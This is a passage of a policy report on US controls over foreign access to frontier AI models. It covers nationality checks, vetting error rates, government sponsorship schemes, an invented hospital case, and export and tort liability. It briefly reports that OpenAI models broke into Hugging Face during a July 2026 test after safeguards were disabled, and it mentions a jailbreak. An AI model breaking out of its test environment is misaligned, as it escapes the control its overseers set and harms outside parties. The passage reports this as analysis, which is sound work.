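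A careful attacker can make requests that look like a defender's, and the provider may notice the pattern only after giving a harmful answer. The provider also can't see where an answer goes once the user has it. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that the June order would not have prevented an American from asking the question and forwarding the result to a foreigner. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

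### Why nationality is harder to check

A provider can guess a user's location from their internet connection and confirm their employer by sending a message to a company email address. It has no similarly easy way to check nationality, as Anthropic found in June. Many official documents don't show nationality. Anthropic accepts driving licences, for example, which many foreigners in Texas hold. Dual citizens can choose which passport to show. Even a passport may not show whether someone is a foreign person under US export law, since a French citizen with a green card is not one.

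Employers are better placed than AI providers to check users' nationality. Anthropic, for example, collects nationality and right-to-work information from its own job applicants. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A bank with such controls could certify that everyone in a given workspace was American, but no employer can do this for the millions of people with personal accounts.

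Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a nationality test since June. Anthropic's identity checks, sometimes mistaken for a response to the order, began in April. The company published its terms for biometric checks on 8 June, four days before the order, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. Its latest policy, in force since 12 November, bases access on location and company ownership, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports.

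Some users suspect that nationality counts anyway. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from Russians who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a passport. One was living in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic told the user in Georgia that its systems had detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations, but did not name any. It had not commented publicly by 29 October.

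The complaints come from people who were banned and chose to post about it, so they can't show how many Russians passed. Reports from Chinese passport holders are mixed. Some kept their accounts, and one passed a check on 31 October but lost access after a second check on 12 November. A blanket ban on Chinese citizens would not produce that pattern. Anthropic may be treating a passport as one sign that a user is really in an unsupported country. That would be intended as a location rule, but it affects a Russian in New Zealand the same way a nationality rule would, and he has no published rule to argue against.

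### How many hostile applicants get through?

Hostile applicants are presumably rare, so even a good check can flag mostly legitimate people. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a model and 100 of them are hostile. A check that catches 90% of hostile applicants and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will stop 90 hostile applicants and miss 10, but it will also flag 1,998 legitimate ones. A provider that treats every flag as proof of guilt will therefore be wrong about 1,998 of the 2,088 people it flags, or about 96%.

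A second check with the same error rates helps, but the provider has to choose what to do when the two disagree.

| Rule | Hostile stopped | Hostile admitted | Legitimate refused | Share of those refused who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Refuse only if both checks flag | 81 | 19 | 40 | 67% |
| Refuse if either check flags | 99 | 1 | 3,956 | 2% |

Requiring two flags before refusing an applicant spares nearly all the legitimate ones but lets in almost twice as many hostile ones. Refusing on a single flag keeps out more hostile applicants but also turns away more legitimate ones. For an ordinary chatbot, requiring two flags (second row) seems right. Refusing on one flag (third row) makes more sense for something like Specialized Access, where a single bad user could do great harm and there are few applicants to inconvenience.

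These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the ten hostile applicants who passed used excellent forged documents, a second company examining the same documents will probably pass them too. A legitimate applicant who shares a name with a sanctioned person will match on every list. When both checks fail on the same people, the second adds cost without catching any errors. A second check should therefore use different evidence, such as a phone call to the employer after a check on documents.

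Allowing repeated attempts also weakens a check. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to someone whose photograph was blurry. But if each attempt gave a hostile applicant an independent 10% chance of passing, seven attempts would give a 52% chance of getting in. The provider can prevent most of this increase by comparing each application with earlier ones.

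The calculation also assumes that the hundred hostile applicants are separate people with separate aims. If they all work for one intelligence service, the ten who get in may be all it needs. Stopping the other ninety is then worth much less, and more depends on monitoring.

### Vetting the companies' own staff

Employees of AI companies can do more damage than customers, since some can copy the weights or turn off the safeguards. Many employees are foreign. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a report in The Information that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models until the industry objected.

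The article proposes that labs use technology control plans instead. Defence and chip companies have used these for decades to set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Most staff would need only a check of immigration status and restricted-party lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would face questions about regular travel to certain countries, contacts with their officials and business ties there. The few who can move raw weights would go through something like a security clearance, with checks that continue after hiring. Labs would also log staff prompts to internal models and the outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

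California law makes it harder for AI labs to vet employees for espionage risk. An employer that commissions certain background reports must tell the employee about the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report, but a counter-espionage assessment is of little use once its subject has read it. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, offers AI companies government help with vetting. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation.

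Vetting people on their conduct is much better than excluding foreigners, but it may not be as neutral as it sounds. An engineer who visits her parents in Shanghai every year has "regular travel" and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so the questions about conduct will flag many people because of where they come from. If the evidence stays with the government, she can't correct a mistake in it. Even with vetting, Chinese nationals would still need individual licences for some work, because the export rules have exceptions for nationals of partner countries but no comparable one for them.

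### Checks on chips and cloud computing

The R Street Institute correctly traces the know-your-customer (KYC) duty to a banking law against money laundering, and argues that KYC therefore has no legal application to AI companies. But export regulation has its own KYC guidance. If an order makes no sense for the customer's business, the exporter has to ask why. It must not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. This guidance would apply to model providers if remote use of a model were an export, which is disputed.

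A chip exporter has relatively few customers and large orders, so it can investigate each buyer properly before the sale, but it may never see the chips again. A model provider has far too many customers to investigate, but it can monitor use and end access at any time. Avellar and Grunewald point out that KYC can't serve as continuing surveillance of chips, and they recommend other methods for that, such as measuring how quickly an installed chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip should be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. They warn that a skilled opponent can distort the measurement.

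Cloud companies are in between, since they rent out chips that stay in their own buildings. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, require foreign resellers to do the same, and report foreign customers who trained certain powerful AI models. It had not finalised the rule when the Trump administration took office a year later. Avellar and Grunewald still described export regulation of cloud access as a future possibility in September 2026. The chip rule of November 2026 puts the duty on companies that supply data centres with chips, but a careful supplier will now ask a data centre who its customers are.

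The 2024 proposal targeted companies whose customers run their own software, so it would probably not have covered a bank that only sends questions to Mythos. Resellers of model access are a closer parallel. OpenAI has decided by itself to require approval, from 20 November 2026, for outside services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

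Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that independent auditors verify whether exporters carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Similar audits would be useful for model providers, because the public now has only the providers' own descriptions of how they vet users.

### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks create a collection of passport scans and face images that could attract thieves. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that users worried their data would be used for other purposes. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on the documents, that Persona holds the images, and that its own staff look at them only when necessary, for example to decide an appeal. Using Persona means fewer copies, but it puts many people's documents in one place. Anthropic also makes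 an exception for valid legal demands, so a court may be able to obtain a foreigner's passport scan.

Other people can't pass the check at all. Anthropic rejects temporary paper documents, which may be all that a refugee has. Small security firms in countries where the accepted certificates are rare will find it harder to prove their competence. OpenAI's Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and the company tells rejected applicants that its support staff can't overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of success.

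Providers can answer that most people never need the restricted versions, since Anthropic's ordinary models can review code and patch known flaws without special approval. That is a good answer for someone refused Mythos, but not for the Russians who lost their whole accounts. Providers also have a reason to be vague, because a detailed explanation would help a hostile applicant do better next time. They could still tell people which step they failed, for example because a document was unreadable or ownership was in question, without revealing how they noticed.

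Human review would not be very expensive either. In the invented example, spending an hour on each of the 2,088 flagged applicants would take one employee little more than a working year.

Providers could intrude less on users' privacy by collecting less information. The Toronto bank has already checked its employees' documents, and Canada's regulator already knows who owns the bank. Either could confirm a single fact to Anthropic, such as that an engineer works in the security team, without sending a passport to Persona. Anthropic would then have to decide how far to trust them and what should happen if they were wrong.

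## What would it mean for a government to sponsor a user?

A government that sponsors a foreign user of a frontier model would vouch for the user and accept duties for the user's conduct. As of December 2026, no government has publicly announced that it will do this.

Japan came closest to sponsoring users in June, when its finance ministry secured access to Mythos for some Japanese banks through the US Treasury. But Japan's government does not appear to have accepted any responsibility for how the banks behave.

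American officials already approve some users. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, and that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. Officials who approve a company this way promise nothing about its conduct. The company also gets few assurances, since the executive order of 2 June, as Just Security points out, doesn't define "trusted partner" or specify how long a partner's early access lasts.

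The published proposals give little detail. Woodward and Rogoyski want smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access with the states that produce the models, as part of a strategy that also includes open-weight models and shared regional computing. They note that government users in allied countries lost access to the models in June and had no contractual remedy, which a guarantee could provide.

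No existing alliance covers the use of models, so alliances are only an analogy for sponsorship. According to Axios, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, in late June, while the US was restricting their access to frontier models. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes a State Department programme from August, but that programme concerns goods rather than access to models. NATO membership did not guarantee access either. Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that at first only a few countries, including the UK, could even evaluate Mythos.

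### The G7 talks on trusted partners

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, just after the US order. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users. They spoke mainly to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), a Reuters report based on three diplomatic sources.

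One of the sources said the partners could be countries or companies. If Canada were the partner, Canadian officials might choose which banks and hospitals got the model. If the Toronto bank were the partner, American officials would choose the bank directly, and Canada might have no role.

The White House did not commit itself. An official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working on its security concerns about the model, according to the longer version of the Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

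President Macron of France pushed hardest for access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter) reports that he expected progress within weeks and argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. At a lunch on the last day of the summit, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lunch produced nothing binding.

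The official documents contain no access scheme. *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026) lists all nine statements the G7 leaders adopted, and none is about access to models. In the passage on frontier AI in *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (G7, 2026), the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss risks and opportunities, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. Macron also announced that a number of democracies would build a platform to set common standards and share what they learn about security. Ministers were to finish that work in September.

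Some websites describe a detailed draft of a trusted-partner scheme, but neither Reuters nor the official documents mention one. A month after the summit, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still called the programme a "reported" initiative.

The talks probably lost urgency on 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls and there was no longer a ban to seek exemption from. By the autumn, the ministers were discussing safety. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to his G7 counterparts on 22 September about an international organisation for AI safety. The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the chair issued a statement on AI security. One option was a high-level group of experts, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*.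 Such a group might one day negotiate access, but the G7 has not announced any plan for it to do so.

### Three possible arrangements

The simplest form of sponsorship is nomination by the host government. Canada, for example, would send Washington and Anthropic a list of institutions it would vouch for, and the Americans could accept or reject each one. American officials would learn more from a regulator's judgement than from an application form, but they would still have to look at every name, which would be slow if thirty countries each nominated a hundred institutions.

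In another arrangement, an agency of the home government backs the foreign applicant. The US Treasury might support the Toronto bank because American banks exchange large payments with it every day. Bessent seems to have done roughly this for Japan's banks. The arrangement appeals to applicants because a Treasury official can argue with the Commerce Department from inside the government. But agencies will tend to back institutions whose failure would hurt Americans, so the Treasury has little reason to do the same for a children's hospital in Winnipeg.

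The two governments could also agree on a quota. If Canada had 40 places, it could fill them as it liked within agreed rules, and the US would not review each choice. A quota could also limit how much computing power foreigners use, which was one of the White House's objections in April. But a quota that counted institutions would do little to limit that use, because a bank with 400 programmers running agents all night may use a hundred times as much computing power as a hospital with a security team of 12.

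Government sponsorship is worth the effort only for a model like Mythos, not for an ordinary one. It seems best to start by having the host government nominate users and giving Washington a deadline to object, because under a quota Washington would have to trust choices it had not seen. A host government that made sound nominations for a few years could then ask for a quota.

### What older schemes teach

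Governments have vouched for users of dangerous things for a long time, and three American schemes show different ways of dividing the work.

Under the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a federal regulation, a US company can get a security clearance to handle classified information only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The sponsor vouches only that the company needs the information for real work. A separate security agency (the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for most defence contractors) then examines the company's owners and senior managers, and later inspects the company. If classified information leaks, the company must investigate and report the leak. The security agency can bar the company from new classified work until it fixes the problem, or revoke its clearance.

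Assessing need separately from trustworthiness would work well for AI models. A health ministry can judge whether a hospital needs Mythos, but it is badly placed to judge whether one of the hospital's engineers works for a foreign intelligence service.

Clearances also work across borders. The US and some of its allies have agreed to protect each other's secrets about as well as their own. Each government clears its own companies, and the other accepts its written assurance. This arrangement is the closest existing model for host nomination, but it requires security services to have compared their rules in detail and governments to be able to punish people for leaks.

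**Arms sales.** A foreign buyer of major American weapons signs an end-user certificate (form DSP-83), promising not to resell or transfer them without US permission. If the buyer is private, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations let the State Department require the buyer's government to sign too. That government then vouches for the company, much as it would for a hospital it sponsored as an AI user.

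The Arms Export Control Act requires a programme of end-use monitoring, under which American embassy staff visit buyers and, for some sensitive weapons, check serial numbers against a list. A private buyer that breaks its promise can expect to be refused further licences, but a government is much harder to punish. Congress cut off arms to Turkey in 1975 after Turkey used American weapons to invade Cyprus. Turkey responded by suspending American operations at bases on its territory, and Congress agreed to end the embargo in 1978. A sponsor that is also an important ally will know it has similar leverage.

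Monitoring a model is easier than monitoring weapons in one respect, because the provider can see every request and turn the model off in minutes, while nobody can recall a missile. But inspectors can't count the copies of an answer that describes an unpatched flaw the way they can count missiles.

Since 2007, the Validated End-User scheme, set out in section 748.15 of the Export Administration Regulations, has let approved companies in certain countries, at first China and then India, receive specified American goods without a new licence for each shipment. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, among others, must vote unanimously to admit a company but can remove one by majority vote. In effect, the American government vouches for the company, and its officials may inspect the company's site. When Commerce extended the scheme to data centres in 2024, it added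 that the host government might have to give assurances too.

The committee can narrow or revoke a company's status after a breach, but a company can also lose it without one. In August 2025 Commerce announced it was ending the status of chip plants that Samsung and SK Hynix ran in China. It described the change as closing a loophole and did not accuse either company of diverting anything. The companies got 120 days to prepare. Anthropic's foreign customers got no time to prepare in June 2026, so even a guarantee of notice would be an improvement for them.

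### A hospital network from nomination to reinstatement

Hospitals are a natural case for sponsorship. The Brennan Center says that Mythos could help defend them and that attackers could use it to shut them down. Suppose Portugal and the United States have agreed on host nomination for a future Mythos model, and a network of 14 public hospitals near Porto wants to test its patient records system and the software that controls its infusion pumps. Everything that follows is invented, except Anthropic's existing rules on keys and records.

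**Nomination.** In March the network applies to Portugal's national cybersecurity centre. The health ministry confirms the need, and the centre checks that the hospitals have enough staff to patch what the model finds. The centre asks for a list of users and gets 12 names, nine of them hospital employees. The other three work for the company that maintains the records system, so the centre adds that company to the application. In April it nominates the network.

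**Vetting.** The centre confirms the identities and jobs of all 12 people and who owns the maintenance company. Anthropic checks how the hospitals protect their accounts and whether any user has misused a model before. US officials compare the names with intelligence they may not be able to share. They have 30 days to object, and in this case they don't. If they did, they would have to tell the centre at least whether the problem was a person, an owner or the hospitals' security.

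**Undertakings.** In May the parties sign an agreement. Since each depends on the others, each has something to promise.

| Party | Promises | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | To test only systems it owns or has permission to test; to name every user; to report stolen credentials within 24 hours; to tell manufacturers about flaws in their products | A year of access, and written reasons for any suspension |
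| Portuguese centre | To inspect the network once a year; to investigate incidents and share the findings | A say in who gets the model, and early warning of trouble |
| Anthropic | To monitor use; to suspend as little as it safely can; to keep an ordinary model available | Facts about the users that it could not check itself |
| US government | To answer nominations within 30 days; to give 60 days' notice before ending access, except in an emergency | The right to object and to see incident reports |

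The emergency exception is the weak point of the agreement, because a government can call almost anything an emergency. The agreement could require the US to give reasons within a week, and the exception could lapse after 30 days unless officials renew it in writing. The agreement would also need a separate clause on who pays for a broken promise.

**Access and logging.** Anthropic issues credentials to the 12 users in June, under its usual rules on replacing keys and keeping records. The model may probe only listed network addresses that the hospitals control. The hospitals log who started each task and which system it touched, remove patient details, and keep the log for a year. The Portuguese centre can inspect the log but does not routinely see the prompts, because they would amount to a guide to breaking into the hospitals.

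Things go well for four months. The model finds a flaw that would let someone change the dose on an infusion pump over the network. The hospitals isolate the pumps and tell the manufacturer, which releases a patch for every customer, including hospitals in countries with no access to Mythos.

On a Saturday night in October, someone using one of the maintenance company's credentials asks the model to examine a server that belongs to an insurance company in Madrid and is not on the list. Anthropic's software blocks and flags the request, and an employee looks at it eleven minutes later. The user may have mistyped an address, may be dishonest or may have lost control of the account, and Anthropic can't tell which from the traffic.

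**Suspension.** Anthropic suspends that credential at once and alerts the hospitals and the Portuguese centre. An hour later, it finds that the same account had asked several odd questions that week about software the hospitals don't use, so it suspends the maintenance company's other two users. The nine hospital employees keep their access because nothing connects them to the problem and they are still fixing the records system. Anthropic also sends the US government a short report.

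On Monday the centre's investigators examine the maintenance company's laptops and find that an attacker had stolen a session from one of them. The model had already described a flaw in a program that the Madrid insurer also runs. Suspending the account could not undo that disclosure, so the centre warns its Spanish counterpart, which tells the insurer to install a patch.

**Reinstatement.** The centre sends its findings to everyone within ten days. It recommends that the three outside users work only on computers the hospitals manage and log in with physical security keys. Anthropic tests the new set-up and proposes to restore their access. US officials have five working days to object and do not. The three users regain access after 24 days, and for the next two months a hospital employee must approve each task they start.

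Much of this could happen without a sponsor, because Anthropic could block the request and suspend the account under its ordinary terms. The sponsor was most useful on Monday morning, when somebody had to seize laptops in Porto and call an insurer's regulator in Madrid. An American company has no power to seize the laptops and no established way to contact the regulator.

### Can a host government be trusted to vouch?

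The hospital story assumes that the Portuguese centre is competent and honest. A real sponsor would have reasons to behave differently.

A sponsoring government may favour its own firms. A place in the scheme is valuable, and a state-owned telecoms company can lobby for one much more easily than a rural hospital can. If Canada had 40 places and gave 30 of them to its largest banks and energy companies, it could defend each choice but would still leave out the institutions least able to protect themselves. Publishing the criteria, reserving some places for small operators and giving rejected applicants a right to ask for reasons would help. The AI developer's home government has little motive to insist on these measures, because it cares mainly about keeping dangerous users out.

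A sponsor may also hide an incident to protect its reputation or a national champion. The penalties affect how tempting this is. Suppose a sponsor loses two places in the scheme when it reports a serious incident and ten when it is caught concealing one. If the chance of being caught is 10%, a sponsor that conceals an incident loses one place on average, so it does better by hiding the incident than by reporting it. Above 20%, it does better by reporting. If it would also lose ten places for reporting, concealment is always at least as attractive. An agreement should therefore punish an honest report lightly or not at all, and reserve the heavy penalty for concealment.

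Anthropic's own records make it hard to hide misuse that shows up in the traffic. They are little help if an employee copies a legitimate answer and sells it, in which case Anthropic depends almost entirely on the sponsor's honesty.

If South Korea's government had sponsored SK Telecom, it could have examined the company's alleged ties to China and presented evidence to Washington. But American officials might have discounted that evidence because a government has an interest in defending one of its country's largest companies. A sponsor's assurances are more credible when it has sometimes refused to vouch for its own country's firms.

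The hardest problem is that a host government could use sponsorship to spy. Its intelligence service could ask a sponsored hospital to run a few extra searches, or get an organisation it controls onto the list. Allies spy on each other, and a host government could easily justify using Mythos this way by pointing to US agencies, which Stanciuc reports have been testing it for espionage. A written promise to use the model only for defence would deter some officials. Limiting the model to addresses the hospital controls is better, because it works even when the promise is insincere. But someone could still find flaws in widely used software on the hospital's own machines and exploit them elsewhere. A government agency that wants the model for itself should therefore not count as its own sponsor.

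The home government can abuse the arrangement too. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states may have to limit technology cooperation with China, or buy from particular suppliers, to keep their access. They point to the United Arab Emirates, which accepted terms of this kind in its AI partnership with the US. Under sponsorship, a hospital could lose its security tools because of a trade dispute, despite having done nothing wrong. The European Commission seems alert to this danger. As its officials prepared a technology dialogue with Washington that would cover frontier models, its spokesman told Axios that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

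### Users without a sponsor

Some governments can't afford to inspect anyone, and the US government doesn't trust some others. A hospital in such a country may be in more danger than the one near Porto, because attackers look for weak systems. A regional body or a neighbouring state might vouch for the hospital, but it would need permission to inspect there and would have little to gain. An international health organisation would have more reason to help, but would probably lack the investigators.

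For most of these hospitals, it would be more practical to give the model to the companies that make their software. As in the invented case, one manufacturer with access can patch the same infusion pump in a hundred countries, and nobody has to decide whether to trust their governments. This does not help with systems a hospital has built or configured itself, but it could use an open-weight model for those. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained copies of such models and the computers to run them. They note that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and deciding what to patch first, does not need a frontier model.

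Other institutions could get a sponsor but have good reasons to refuse one. For example, a university group in Lisbon might study the security of the government's tax website. If it needed the government's backing to use the best model, officials could delay the nomination whenever the research became embarrassing, without giving that as the reason. Newspapers and human rights groups that investigate spyware would be in the same position. Even a friendly sponsor would want to know who was on the team and perhaps what they were testing, and a research group may have promised its sources not to reveal this.

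Anthropic and OpenAI currently let organisations apply directly, and a sponsorship scheme should keep that route open. The university could then show its competence with published research and accept closer monitoring by the provider instead of needing a government's endorsement. Applying this way would be slower and more intrusive than sponsorship would be for a well-connected bank. But if direct applicants were given a weaker model than sponsored users, the groups best placed to find flaws in a government's systems would have to use it.

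## Who is liable if access is misused or withdrawn?

Suppose the invented story of the hospitals near Porto had gone worse. The attacker who stole a session from the maintenance company uses the flaw that Mythos described that same weekend, before anyone has warned the insurer in Madrid, and copies the records of 200,000 policyholders. The insurer spends €8 million on repairs, lawyers and letters to customers. The attacker owes it that money under almost any country's law, but police catch few attackers, and those they catch can seldom pay that much. The insurer will therefore try to recover the money from Anthropic, the hospitals, the maintenance company, or the Portuguese cybersecurity centre that vouched for them.

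No court is known to have decided such a case. Most of the rules a judge would apply are decades old and fairly clear, but it is uncertain how they fit a crime in which a model did part of the work.

### Export penalties for the provider

The US government can punish a provider even when nobody was harmed. For example, if Commerce again required a licence for foreign use of Mythos, which it may not have the power to do, Anthropic could be punished for continuing to serve the hospitals for a month because of a mistake in its customer records.

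The mistake would not be a defence to a civil penalty. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted that the government could impose one without proving that the company knew it was breaking the rules. That case concerned an earlier statute, but BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, still penalises honest errors. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter penalized for shipments to restricted Chinese entity* describes a penalty for 74 shipments that the exporter's screening system missed because of a data entry error. The same firm's *$1.7 million penalty for export violations* describes a company that sold to restricted Chinese buyers through distributors, unaware that it needed a licence. BIS blamed the violations on the company's lack of compliance procedures.

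Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a criminal conviction also requires that the offender acted wilfully. An Anthropic manager who read the Commerce letter and told staff to keep the hospitals connected anyway would risk conviction, while an employee who overlooked one account among thousands would not. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*.

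The same official page puts the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation (a figure from January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The total penalty depends largely on what counts as one violation, which nobody has settled for a hosted model. Suppose the 12 hospital users sent 30,000 prompts during the month, under a contract worth $300,000.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum civil penalty |
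|---|---|---|
| Each prompt | 30,000 | About $11.2 billion |
| Each account | 12 | About $4.5 million |
| The contract | 1 | $600,000, twice its value |

The case of the 74 shipments suggests counting each delivery, and the closest equivalent here is each answer to a prompt. But a penalty of $11 billion for one hospital customer would be absurd, and BIS usually settles for much less than the maximum. The $1.7 million penalty covered 18 alleged violations, or about $94,000 each. In 2026 BIS did impose the maximum, $252.5 million, over chipmaking equipment that went to China through South Korea. That was twice the value of the transactions, and Mondaq's *Export enforcement update huge penalty imposed for semiconductor re-exports to China* calls such a penalty uncommon.

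The number of violations probably matters most in settlement talks. BIS warns in its penalty guidelines that if a company does not settle, the formal charges may include more violations than the draft charges did. A provider facing one violation per contract could risk arguing in court that remote use is not an export, but one facing a violation per prompt would have a strong reason to settle, which would leave the legal question open. In June, serving a million foreign accounts for one more day would have exposed Anthropic to about $374 billion in penalties, even at one violation per account. That may help explain why it cut off all users rather than guess which ones were foreign.

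Commerce can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting controlled items, as the Federal Register (2024) sets out. If using a model counts as an export, an export ban could end a provider's entire foreign business, which a fine probably would not.

### Claims by victims

To win a negligence claim against Anthropic, the Madrid insurer would have to show that the company owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused the loss.

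Anthropic could hardly claim that the crime was unforeseeable. In the prospectus for its share sale, it warns that people could misuse its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Carelessness would be harder to prove, because Anthropic blocked the request aimed at the insurer's server and had an employee look at it within eleven minutes. But the stolen account had been asking odd questions all week, and the insurer's lawyers would ask why nobody noticed on Tuesday.

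Causation might be Anthropic's best defence. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic showed that much weaker models could find the same flaws. If an open-weight model can also find the flaw in the insurer's software, the attacker may not have needed Mythos.

The outcome would also depend on which country's law applies. In many American states, someone who has no contract with the defendant cannot recover purely financial losses in negligence, however careless the defendant was. Spanish law allows such claims more readily, and a court in the EU would normally apply it because the damage occurred in Spain. A liability cap in Anthropic's contract with the hospitals would not protect Anthropic against the insurer, which never signed it.

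The provider has fewer excuses when no customer is involved. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, much of the press coverage described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts responsibility away from human failures, such as disabling the safeguards and poorly isolating the test environment. A negligence claim would concern those failures.

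Product liability could help a victim who can't prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including software used over a network. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what it owes the victim. But only individuals can claim, mainly for injury and for damage to private property or data, so the insurer would get nothing under the directive. If an attacker injured a patient in Porto by changing the dose on an infusion pump, the patient could sue the pump's manufacturer, and perhaps Anthropic.

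The claim against Anthropic would be difficult because a model that describes a flaw to someone logged in as an approved defender has done what it was built to do, whereas a pump that accepts commands from strangers is clearly defective. The patient would have to persuade a judge that people are entitled to expect more of the model. American courts also have not agreed that software is a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide.

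### The hospitals, their contractor and their staff

The hospitals' liability to Anthropic depends first on their contract. If it has a clause like OpenAI's, which makes customers responsible for everything done under their credentials, Anthropic could ask the hospitals to repay whatever it had to pay the insurer, even though neither the hospitals nor Anthropic knew about the theft. The hospitals would then claim against the maintenance company, whose laptop the attacker got into. These are ordinary contract claims, and they would probably end with a small firm that can't pay €8 million.

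The insurer could also sue the maintenance company directly for failing to protect the laptop. The insurer will face claims too, since EU data protection law lets the 200,000 policyholders seek compensation from it as the company that held their records and ran the flawed program.

If the model's answer contained controlled technology and the hospitals passed it to a company in Brazil, that would be a reexport under US rules, and the hospitals could face a penalty. Showing the technology to a Brazilian employee in Porto can also count as a reexport. These rules are well established for technical data. Letting that employee type prompts would be a reexport only under the disputed theory that the June order relies on.

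Criminal law is simpler, because breaking into a computer is a crime in Portugal whatever tool the person uses. The crime requires intent, so a hospital engineer who mistyped an address would be unlikely to be convicted. Approval from Anthropic or the Portuguese centre would not help an engineer who deliberately probed the insurer's server, since neither can give permission on the insurer's behalf. Since December 2025, Portuguese law has exempted good-faith security researchers under strict conditions, including prompt disclosure of what they find. This exemption might protect the university group in Lisbon that studies the tax website, but it would not protect an employee who sold the flaw.

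### Can anyone sue the sponsor?

Courts in one country generally can't hear claims against another country's government. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects Portugal and its agencies unless an exception applies, and the most useful one covers commercial activity. In a 1992 case about Argentine bonds, the Supreme Court held that a government acts commercially when it does the kind of thing a private party does in a market, whatever its motive.

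Sponsorship mixes commercial and regulatory activity. If Portugal promised in writing to cover Anthropic's losses, it would be acting like a bank or insurer selling a guarantee, so an American court could probably hear a claim on that promise. Inspecting a hospital and certifying it to the US government looks more like regulation, so Portugal would probably keep its immunity for that work. No court has ruled on either point in a case about access to AI.

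Another exception covers injuries in the United States, but it may be of little use against a sponsor that spies. A man in Maryland sued Ethiopia for infecting his computer with spyware. In 2017 an appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because part of the wrong had happened abroad.

The Madrid insurer could avoid the immunity problem by suing in Portugal, where the Portuguese state can't claim immunity as a foreign state. The insurer would still have to show that the centre did its checks badly and that better checks would have prevented the theft. This looks hopeless on the facts of the story, because the centre identified the users correctly and the attacker stole the session afterwards.

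### Does vouching make the attack the state's act?

States are also responsible to each other under international law, so Spain might complain to Portugal on the insurer's behalf. The usual guide to this responsibility is a set of articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat many of the articles as binding customary law, although they are not a treaty.

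Under the articles, a state is responsible for what its own officials do and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. A government that vouches only for a hospital's identity and competence falls well short of directing or controlling it. Far greater involvement was not enough in 1986, when the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the US, because the US had not been shown to control the operations in which the abuses occurred.

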